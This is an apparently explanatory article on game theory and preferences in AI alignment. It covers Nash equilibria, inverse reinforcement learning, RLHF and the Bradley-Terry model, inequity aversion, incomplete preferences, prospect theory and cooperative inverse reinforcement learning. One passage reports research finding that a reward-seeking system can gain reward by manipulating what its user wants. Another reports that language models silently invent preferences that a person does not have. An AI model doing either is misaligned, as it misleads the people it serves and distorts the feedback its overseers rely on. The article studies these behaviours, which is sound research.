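# Game theory and preferences when AI systems interact with people and with each other

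## What does it mean to have preferences in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. The participants are called players, and a player may be a person, a company, a government or a computer program. Each player chooses a strategy, which is a complete plan of what to do in every situation that could arise, and the strategies together produce an outcome. Payoffs represent a player's preferences. They are numbers assigned to outcomes so that the player always prefers the option with the higher expected payoff. The expected payoff is the average of the payoffs of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A player's utility function is the rule that gives each outcome its payoff.

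The word "preference" means less in game theory than it does in everyday use. A payoff doesn't include the player's reasons, and it need not represent money or anything selfish. If a player cares about the other players, or about keeping a promise, the payoffs already reflect that concern.

When the player is an AI system, it usually acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The system is called the agent. For example, a self-driving car is an agent, and its principal is the passenger, or perhaps the company that runs the fleet.

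No player controls the others, so each has to ask what to do given what the rest are doing. A strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against particular strategies of the others is a best response to them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, the strategies s form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

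Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where Uᵢ is player i's utility function and s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Nobody can gain by changing course alone.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs here come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a research field on how AI could help people and machines cooperate. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

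| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −0.5 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's best response in either case, and Column's too, because the game is symmetric. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It leaves both players with 0 when mutual cooperation would have given them 1 each, so an equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for the players.

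The dilemma depends entirely on the players' preferences. Suppose Row comes to care about Column and adds some fraction w of his payoff to each of her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 1 + w to her and defecting 1.5 − 0.5w. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −0.5 + 1.5w and defecting 0. In both cases, cooperating is better for her when w exceeds one third. The available actions are the same, but this is a different game with a different solution, and nobody could tell which game Row is in without knowing what she wants.

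### Learning what one person wants

Textbook games come with the payoffs given, but when an AI system acts for a real person, someone has to find out what that person's payoffs are. In value learning, the system tries to do this by inferring what the person wants from their behaviour, comparisons or statements. Two forms of value learning matter most here.

Both start from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In chess the reward is easy to write down (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but nobody knows how to write down a reward for cleaning a table well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour of someone who is good at the task and infers a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem as extracting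 a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The assumption of optimality matters because the inference only works if what people do is some guide to what they want.

A common version starts with a guess at how much weight a driver, say, puts on distance, traffic and hills. The algorithm computes how someone with those weights would drive, allowing for some randomness, and compares the distance, traffic and hills on the computed trips with those on the real ones. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the process until the two match. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

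The main obstacle, known since Ng and Russell's paper, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since nothing the person does could then be a mistake. A driver who takes the long way round every morning may dislike traffic lights or may enjoy the river, and an observer can tell which only when the city puts traffic lights on the river road. Rawat and Rust describe the general problem as one in which whole families of reward functions imply the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour once the environment changes. The learner therefore needs a further assumption, such as a known reward for one of the actions. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) likewise lists sensitivity to prior knowledge among the field's central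 challenges.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements instead of their actions, which helps when people can recognise a task done well but cannot demonstrate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video-game player, and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the robot or game player learned to earn high scores. Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

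The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

With scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person picks A about 73 percent of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano's team also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so the model never gives either option more than a 95 percent chance, however far apart the scores are.

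Chatbot developers use the same method on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models.

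### What both methods take for granted

In their standard form, both methods picture one person whose preferences stay put and who has no reason to mislead the learner.

The comparisons used to train a chatbot come from many people, but Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula treats all annotators as if they shared a single preference mechanism. Suppose 60 percent of them always prefer blunt answers and 40 percent always prefer gentle ones. The best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which describes one person with a weak, inconsistent preference for bluntness, unlike any of the actual annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among several of the formula's assumptions that often fail in practice. Another is transitivity, the assumption that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

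Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system that is learning them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that ignoring this can do harm, since a system that is rewarded for satisfying its user can get more reward by changing what the user wants. They compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for change, and found that each either tolerated influence that users would not want or made the system too cautious. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes most alignment methods for treating preferences as "asocial", meaning independent of what other people want and of the norms of their society.

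The remaining assumption is that people report their preferences honestly. Dafoe and colleagues describe the person in inverse reinforcement learning as oblivious or indifferent to the learner, and the 10 percent allowance for random answers in the backflip experiment accounts for mistakes but not deliberate misreporting. An annotator who knows that the labels will shape a model that everyone uses may benefit from exaggerating. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this problem as central once parties with conflicting values train the same model.

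None of this matters much for a simulated backflip, but that is less clear for route choice. Traffic consists of other drivers with their own destinations, some of whom may be following the same app, though to a single driver it is a feature of the road, like a hill.

### Why other players need to know

One person's preferences matter to others even when nobody is in conflict. Dafoe and colleagues show this with what they call a one-sided assurance game. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problem C and problem D. Column prefers to work on C whatever Row does, and would like Row to work on it too. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together.

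| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| Row works on C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row works on D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column gets 1 or 0.5 from working on C and nothing from working on D, so a Row who knows these payoffs predicts that Column will choose C, chooses C as well, and both get 1. Now suppose Row does not know Column's payoffs (game theorists call private information of this kind a player's type) and gives probability p to Column's choosing C. Working on C is then worth p − 0.1(1 − p) to Row, and working on D is worth 1 − p, so C is better for Row only if p is above 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. A Row who thinks Column's two choices equally likely expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, and chooses D. Column still works on C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, instead of 1 each, only because Row did not know what Column wanted.

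Better value learning would help here, but the system would have to learn the values of someone other than its own principal. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination. Vertical coordination is between a person and their machine, where the person's preferences have priority and the machine should serve them. If that succeeds completely, the two have purely common interests. Horizontal coordination is between two or more principals, all of whose preferences count, and it involves bargaining, trust, commitment and deciding whether to believe the other side's claims. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. For example, two cars may each serve their passenger perfectly and still conflict when they reach the same junction at the same time.

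Most horizontal situations mix common and conflicting interests. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the games in which two players have two options each. There are 144 such games if we count only how each player ranks the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. Players therefore have plenty to gain from knowing each other's preferences, but the same paper gives three reasons why this is hard. People probably cannot state their preferences about broad matters completely, and they may not have full conscious access to them. These two problems arise even when everyone's interests align. When interests conflict, people may also do better by misrepresenting what they want. In the assurance game, Column has no reason to do this and could settle the matter by telling Row the truth. But if two drivers are heading for each other on a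 narrow road, each would gain from being thought to prefer crashing to swerving.

At best, value learning estimates what one person wants. When others have preferences too, game theory can help work out what each player will do given their beliefs about the rest, what information they benefit from revealing, and which arrangements will last once everyone has adjusted. Cai and colleagues caution that such results hold only under stated assumptions and that game theory is not a general solution to alignment. Game theory takes the payoffs as given, so its conclusions about Row and Column can only be as accurate as the payoffs in the table.

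## How must preferences be written down so that a game can be solved?

A payoff table can contain more or less information than a question about the game requires. Some questions can be answered just from the order in which each player ranks the outcomes. Others depend on how strongly each player prefers one outcome to another, or on what the players believe about each other. Each further piece of information is harder to get from a real person, so it helps to know which questions need it.

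### When a ranking is enough

Ranking the outcomes from best to worst is the way of writing down a player's preferences that requires the least information. Economists call payoffs ordinal when only their order matters. Ordinal payoffs are enough to find every pure equilibrium, which is an equilibrium in which no player randomises. To check one, we only ask whether any player would prefer an outcome she could reach by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs.

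In the prisoner's dilemma, Row's outcomes from best to worst are defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. The payoffs 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 represent that ranking, and so do 0, −1, −2 and −3, which *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses for the same game in simulations described below. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium with either set of payoffs.

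The game of Chicken cannot be fully solved using only the players' rankings of the outcomes. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each either swerves or drives on.

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Row drives on | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on. Two drivers who have never met cannot tell from the ranking which equilibrium they are in. Some games have no pure equilibrium at all. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match and Column wins if they differ, so the loser always wishes they had shown the other side. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players can randomise.

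### How bad is a crash?

A player who faces randomised strategies is choosing between gambles, so her payoffs have to express how she ranks gambles as well as sure outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that numbers can do this if the player's preferences meet four conditions, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists:

- Completeness: she can rank any two gambles.
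- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: her preferences change smoothly with the probabilities.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when both come with the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

A player who meets all four conditions acts as if she were maximising an expected payoff.

One way to find Row's numbers is to ask her to compare outcomes with gambles. In Chicken, we assign 1.5 to her favourite outcome, driving on while Column swerves, and 0 to a crash. We then ask what chance of her favourite outcome, with a crash otherwise, would be exactly as good as being the only one to swerve. If she answers one in three, swerving alone is worth 0.5. If she answers two in three for both drivers swerving, that outcome is worth 1.

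The 1.5 and the 0 were arbitrary, as the units and zero point of a thermometer are. Two utility functions represent the same preferences over gambles exactly when we can get one from the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) rely on this standard result in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* when they compare an agent's preferences with its principal's. Economists call payoffs measured on such a scale cardinal. Because each person's scale is arbitrary, we still can't use cardinal payoffs to compare Row's gain with Column's loss, which becomes a problem when one AI system serves several people.

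With cardinal payoffs we can find the third equilibrium of Chicken, in which both drivers randomise. Each must be indifferent between swerving and driving on, since a driver who preferred one would always choose it. If Column swerves with probability q, Row gets q + 0.5(1 − q) from swerving and 1.5q from driving on. These are equal when q is 0.5. The game is symmetric, so Row also swerves half the time, and the cars crash in 25 percent of encounters.

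If a crash is worth −1 to both drivers instead of 0, every ranking stays the same, and so do the two pure equilibria. But driving on is now worth 1.5q − (1 − q) to Row, which equals the value of swerving when q, the chance that the other driver swerves, is 0.75. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver therefore swerves three times out of four, and crashes fall to 6.25 percent of encounters. With this payoff, both drivers are less willing to gamble. Before, Row preferred a gamble between her favourite outcome and a crash to a sure lone swerve if her chance of the favourite outcome was better than one in three. Now that chance must be better than 60 percent. If a crash is worth −10, the drivers crash in about 0.2 percent of encounters.

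Column's probability of swerving depends on Row's payoffs, because it must make Row indifferent between swerving and driving straight. If only Column comes to dread the crash more, then in the new equilibrium Row swerves 75 percent of the time and Column still swerves half the time. An agent playing this equilibrium for Row needs to know how Column feels about gambles, which is much more than how he ranks the outcomes.

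The scores that a reward model learns from people's comparisons may not contain this information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one option over the other. Almost everyone would choose 11 euros over 10 every time, so the model gives a trivial difference a large gap. If someone wavers between two careers, the model gives them similar scores, even if the decision matters a great deal to her. To learn how much risk a person would accept for a better outcome, a system has to observe her making choices that involve risk, or assume that how reliably she chooses between options is a good substitute.

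### Putting concern for others into the numbers

Payoffs already include a player's concern for others, so if we solve the prisoner's dilemma and then add that Row will cooperate anyway because she is kind, we wrote down the wrong payoffs. This mistake is easy to make in experiments, where researchers control how much money each person receives but not how much that person cares about the other's share.

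Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a well-known way to turn money into payoffs in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). If Row receives an amount x and Column receives y, Row's payoff is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

Alpha measures how much Row dislikes being behind, and beta how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so beta is never larger than alpha.

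Suppose the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma are amounts of money. When one player defects against a cooperator, they end up 2 apart, with 1.5 and −0.5. Row's payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1 | −0.5 − 2α |
| Row defects | 1.5 − 2β | 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row has no reason to defect as long as 1 is at least 1.5 − 2β, so β must be at least 0.25. If both players dislike being ahead at least that much, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, however strongly they feel about fairness, because cooperating with a defector costs Row money and leaves her behind.

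If Row adds more than a third of Column's payoff to her own, she cooperates whatever he does. But if she is inequity-averse, with alpha and beta both at 0.5, she wants to cooperate only if she thinks Column is at least 75 percent likely to cooperate. If alpha rises to 1 because she hates being exploited, the threshold rises to about 83 percent. Someone who knows only that Row "cares about Column" therefore can't tell whether she will cooperate.

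*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to treating preferences as asocial and offers recursive utility functions as a partial remedy. In these, each person's payoff includes a share of the other's payoff. Although the two payoffs are defined in terms of each other, the simplest case is easy to solve. Suppose Row's payoff is her own money, x, plus half of Column's payoff, and Column's payoff is his own money, y, plus half of Row's payoff. Substituting one equation into the other gives Row a payoff of (x + 0.5y)/0.75, which ranks every gamble the same way as x + 0.5y.

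### What the players believe about each other

In the assurance game, Row chose the wrong problem because she didn't know Column's type. John Harsanyi, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967–68), showed how to analyse such games by giving each player a set of possible types. A type describes what the player wants and what probabilities she gives to the other players' types. Each player knows her own type, and everyone knows which types are possible. A strategy specifies what each type would do, and in equilibrium every type does as well as she can given her beliefs.

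The inequity-averse dilemma with alpha and beta at 0.5 shows why the description of a game must include beliefs. Everyone knows that Column is fair-minded. Row may also be fair-minded, or she may care only about her own money, in which case she defects whatever Column does. Column cooperates only if he thinks Row is at least 75 percent likely to cooperate. If he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she is fair-minded, there is an equilibrium in which he and the fair-minded Row both cooperate, while the selfish Row exploits him. If he thinks the chance is only 50 percent, he defects, and a fair-minded Row defects too because she can work out that he will.

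In that last case both players would happily have cooperated, and Row knew what Column wanted. They failed because Column didn't know what Row wanted, and Row knew that he didn't. Even telling Column what Row wants would not be enough if Row doesn't know he has been told. She would still expect him to defect, so she would defect herself, and if he realises this, he will defect too.

The chain of what Row believes about what Column believes about what Row believes can go on for ever. Harsanyi's types let us avoid writing it out, because each type comes with beliefs about the other player's types, which come with beliefs of their own. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that types can represent any coherent chain of such beliefs. Somebody still has to supply the list of types and their probabilities. In the standard version, the players also start from the same probabilities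 and differ only in what they have learned since. Two AI agents that different companies trained on different data have no obvious reason to start from the same probabilities.

### When a player cannot rank the outcomes

Types deal with players who don't know each other's preferences. It is harder to represent a player who neither prefers one of two outcomes nor is indifferent between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Adding a small bonus to either option, such as a hundred euros, would make her prefer that option if she were indifferent, but not if she has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

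A player who can't rank some of her options breaks the completeness condition, so no single utility function represents her preferences. A traditional argument for calling her irrational is that other people can exploit her. Suppose she has an offer of job A and can't rank it against a very different job B. She also can't rank B against job A with a salary cut of 1,000 euros. She might swap A for B and then B for the lower-paid version of A, which would leave her worse off than when she started. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on recent work in decision theory to reply that she is safe if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down. She can follow that rule without ranking the two jobs.

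Games can still be solved when players have incomplete preferences. A Nash equilibrium is then a set of strategies in which no player can reach an outcome they strictly prefer by changing only their own strategy. Sophie Bade showed in *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Preferences* (2005) how to find these equilibria using ordinary games. Each way of filling the gaps in the players' preferences produces a game with complete preferences. Under certain conditions, the equilibria of all these games together are exactly the equilibria of the original game.

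Suppose, for example, that Row and Column promised each other to cooperate before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each cares about both money and keeping the promise but can't weigh one against the other. Whatever Column does, defecting earns Row 0.5 more but breaks her promise, so she strictly prefers neither action. The same is true of Column, so all four outcomes are equilibria. Bade's method gives the same answer. A player defects if keeping the promise is worth less than 0.5 to him or her and cooperates if it is worth more. Either case can hold for each player, which produces all four outcomes. Describing the players more faithfully has left us unable to predict anything about what they will do.

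Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2024) write in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* that Bade's result needs strong conditions to guarantee that suitable ways of filling the gaps exist. They studied a different kind of game, in which two players take turns moving through a network of states, such as rooms in a building. The players have preferences about goals that unfold over time, such as visiting the kitchen and then the living room, but may be unable to rank some of them. One path can achieve several goals at once, so a player can sometimes help the other without doing worse.

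Kulkarni and colleagues proved that every game of this kind has at least one equilibrium. When the players share the same preferences, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the players prefer no other reachable state to the one it leads to. When their preferences are completely opposed, each player's equilibrium strategy must guarantee an outcome whatever the opponent does, and the player must have no way to guarantee a strictly better one. When their preferences are partly aligned, the equilibria also depend on whether a player needs the other's help to do better and whether the other is willing to give it. The results cover only two-player games in which moves have deterministic effects, so they don't apply to traffic, for instance.

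An AI agent that acts for someone whose preferences have gaps also has to notice those gaps. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave ranked preferences to four language models released in 2025 and asked questions about the rankings. Some questions could be answered from the rankings, and others could not because there was too little information. The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions, and in several settings they almost never recognised that those questions were unanswerable.

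When the researchers asked which of two bundles of items a person would prefer, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even against a bundle of 20 items. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped, but one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then also chose it for questions that did have an answer. In these cases, a person could supply the missing information if asked. But an agent that fills such gaps without saying so would also make up a preference for someone who really has none, and would then negotiate based on it.

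### When payoffs depend on what the player expected

In the payoff tables so far, an outcome is worth the same however the player came to it. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they are used to or what they expected. They also feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Waldner and colleagues use a standard formula in which an outcome o is worth

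(o − r)^0.88 if it is at or above the reference point r, and −2.25 · (r − o)^0.88 if it is below.

In Chicken, a driver who swerves alone gets 0.5. If her reference point is 0, she counts this as a gain worth about 0.54. If she expected both drivers to swerve, so that her reference point is 1, she counts it as a loss worth about −1.22. We can't fill in the payoff table until we know what she expects, which depends on how people play.

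Under prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In the version that Waldner and colleagues use, a 1 percent chance of a gain counts as about 5.5 percent. This weighting can leave a game without an equilibrium. In an ordinary game, a player who is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between those actions and any mixture of them. With weighted probabilities, she may be indifferent between the actions but dislike every mixture, so she never randomises. If the game also has no pure equilibrium, it has no equilibrium at all.

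Phillip Leclerc's 2014 thesis, which Waldner and colleagues build on, avoids this by treating the probabilities as other players' beliefs about what someone will do, so nobody has to want to randomise. An equilibrium then exists, though it can differ from the one in ordinary theory. In Ochs' game (the sixth in the table below), Column chooses his first action 20 percent of the time under ordinary theory, but about 5 percent of the time with prospect-theory players. One would expect a drop if Row gives too much weight to a small chance of winning 4.

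Waldner and colleagues then simulated games between such players and ordinary AI agents, which learned by trial and error to maximise their average payoff. The human players were also programs. A "learning human" learned in a similar way but chose actions using prospect theory, while an "aware human" knew the payoffs from the start. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and players remembered either no earlier rounds or the last two. The reference point followed the player's own past payoffs, the opponent's past payoffs or the player's estimate of what the situation was worth. The table lists payoffs from left to right along the top row, then the bottom row.

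| Game | Payoffs | Ordinary prediction | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (−1, −1), (−3, 0); (0, −3), (−2, −2) | Both defect | Nearly all pairs defected. One learning human cooperated about 10% of the time. |
| Matching pennies | (1, 0), (0, 1); (0, 1), (1, 0) | Both mix evenly | Without memory, learning humans beat AI agents. With memory, some took one action 90% of the time, but payoffs stayed about even. |
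| Stag hunt | (3, 3), (0, 2); (2, 0), (1, 1) | Both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or an even mix | Most pairs reached the better equilibrium, stag. Two AI agents without memory settled on hare. |
| Battle of the sexes | (3, 2), (0, 0); (0, 0), (2, 3) | Meet at either event, or a mix | Learning humans never did better than a different kind of opponent. |
| Chicken | (0, 0), (−1, 1); (1, −1), (−10, −10) | One swerves, or each swerves 90% of the time | Two aware humans without memory crashed every time. Learning humans and AI agents were about even. |
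| Ochs' game | (4, 0), (0, 1); (0, 1), (1, 0) | Row mixes evenly, Column picks his first action 20% of the time | Under two of the three reference points, prospect theory changed nearly half of the learning humans' choices in some pairings. |
| Crawford's counterexample | (2, −2), (0, 0); (0, 0), (−1, 1) | See below | Every pair settled on pure strategies. |

The results for the learning humans suggest that prospect theory matters most when a player has to randomise. It changed almost none of their choices in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but a great many in Ochs' game, which has only a mixed equilibrium. Waldner and colleagues found no consistent payoff advantage for either side, and they don't offer the model as a prediction of how people will behave.

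Other results in the study depend less on prospect theory than they seem to. The aware humans choose as if the opponent will always respond optimally to whatever they pick. In Chicken, each therefore expects the other to swerve, and both drive on. Loss aversion does not affect this result, because these players treat the outcome as certain, and the prospect-theory formula never changes the ranking of certain outcomes.

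In Crawford's counterexample, with the payoffs as Waldner and colleagues print them, Row does better with her first action whatever Column does, and Column does better with his second whatever Row does. Ordinary theory therefore predicts pure strategies, which would also explain why two AI agents without prospect-theory preferences behaved in the same way. Waldner and colleagues instead present the game as one whose only ordinary equilibrium is an even mix, and they read the pure strategies as a sign that equilibrium has broken down.

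### Do utility functions misdescribe human values?

Gaps and reference points are problems with fitting numbers to preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in November 2024, makes the deeper objection that preferences themselves describe poorly what people value. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health or beauty. Two drivers may have identical payoffs in Chicken, one because she is afraid of crashing and the other because she thinks it polite to give way. Nobody could predict from the payoff table that the first may start driving on if she gets a safer car, while the second will still swerve.

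A standard reward function adds up rewards for each moment, so it can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, which depends on what someone said earlier. A utility function over whole histories can express this, but then it is even harder to tell from behaviour what someone wants. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may prefer apples, or she may assign a utility of one to that exact sequence of purchases and zero to everything else. Many utility functions are also too hard for a person or a machine to maximise in any reasonable time.

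*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a model in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. It recommends aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected, and treating preferences as evidence about values. A follow-up review of 94 papers on value alignment, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that most of them never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

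The defence of utility functions in games rests on a weaker claim than the view being criticised. To find a best response, a player has to compare the results of each available action against what the others might do, and the others have to be able to predict that comparison. People can have any reasons, but those reasons must lead to choices, which a utility function records compactly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts part of this, noting that a full list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation. It also accepts single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. For agreements between people with different values, it calls for more work that draws on game theory and bargaining theory.

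The defence therefore works best for narrow games. A table for Chicken has to be right about two drivers on one road, but not about their views on courtesy in general. The defence is weaker when agents negotiate over something like where a family should live, because the people involved may not have made the trade-offs that the numbers express. In such cases, Bade's result suggests solving the game for every plausible set of numbers and relying only on conclusions that hold for all of them. In Chicken, any crash value below 0.5 gives the same two pure equilibria, so an agent can rely on those without asking how its principal feels about risk. It can't predict how often the cars will crash in the mixed equilibrium until someone has asked both drivers how they feel about risk.

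## What changes when a person knows that an AI is learning from them?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person being watched does a task as well as she can. If she knows that the system is learning from her and will later work for her, she has a reason to behave differently. A parent teaching a child to tie a shoelace makes the loops slowly and far too large so that the child can follow. An AI that took this for the parent's best attempt would conclude that she likes large loops. To work out what the person will do and what the AI should infer from it, we have to treat them as players who respond to each other.

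### One reward, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game for this situation, which later papers usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world, such as what is on the kitchen counter;
- the actions open to the person and the actions open to the AI;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
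- a reward R(s, aₚ, aₐ; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action aₚ, the AI's action aₐ and a parameter θ that stands for what the person wants;
- the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

Only the person sees θ. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both have the same reward. In Harsanyi's terms, θ is the person's type.

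The AI's goal is always to get the person as much reward as possible, whatever θ turns out to be. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself.

Because the payoffs are identical, the best pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Finding that pair can still be very hard when both players have private information, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the problem into one for a single planner.

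A hypothetical coordinator doesn't know θ. Before each round, she gives the person a list with one instruction for every possible value of θ ("if you want coffee, do this; if you want tea, do that") and gives the AI a single instruction. She then sees what the person does and updates her probabilities for θ. Her problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one player who can't see part of the situation. She can match the result of any pair of strategies in the original game. It follows that the AI needs to keep track of only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

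The number of lists is still a problem. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lists to choose from in every round. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes the calculation exponentially simpler by using the fact that the person has full information. Its method also works for people who don't choose perfectly.

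### Why teaching beats doing the task well

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the person should teach the AI. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot alone makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

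Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she just does her own part as well as possible, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. She would do better to make one of each.

| She makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
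| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 in her own round and gains 4.10 in the robot's. If she cared only about her own round, she would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. In the equilibrium, she does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Above 51/92, making only paperclips is better because it is worth 92θ over both rounds, which is more than the 51 she gets from mixing.

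Hadfield-Menell's team also ran simulations in which a robot learned from a demonstration which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator also visited the other good spot. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, teaching gave better results on all three measures, including how much reward the robot later collected. The demonstrators were programs, so the simulations don't show whether people teach this way.

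People may not play the equilibrium the AI expects. The coordinator's solution assumes that both players can agree on their strategies in advance, but nobody can program the person to follow one. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that wrongly assuming a person is just doing the task is safer than wrongly assuming the person is teaching.

Taking a person literally is the safer assumption because a teacher chooses her behaviour as a best response to an AI that does so. If the AI does take her literally, the result is at least as good as if she had just done the task. An AI that expects teaching has no such guarantee when the person isn't teaching, and it may treat every detour as a hint. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data were consistent with this. In the office-supplies game, neither mistake affects the result, because the robot responds to the person's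 two items in the same way under both assumptions.

### Should the AI let itself be switched off?

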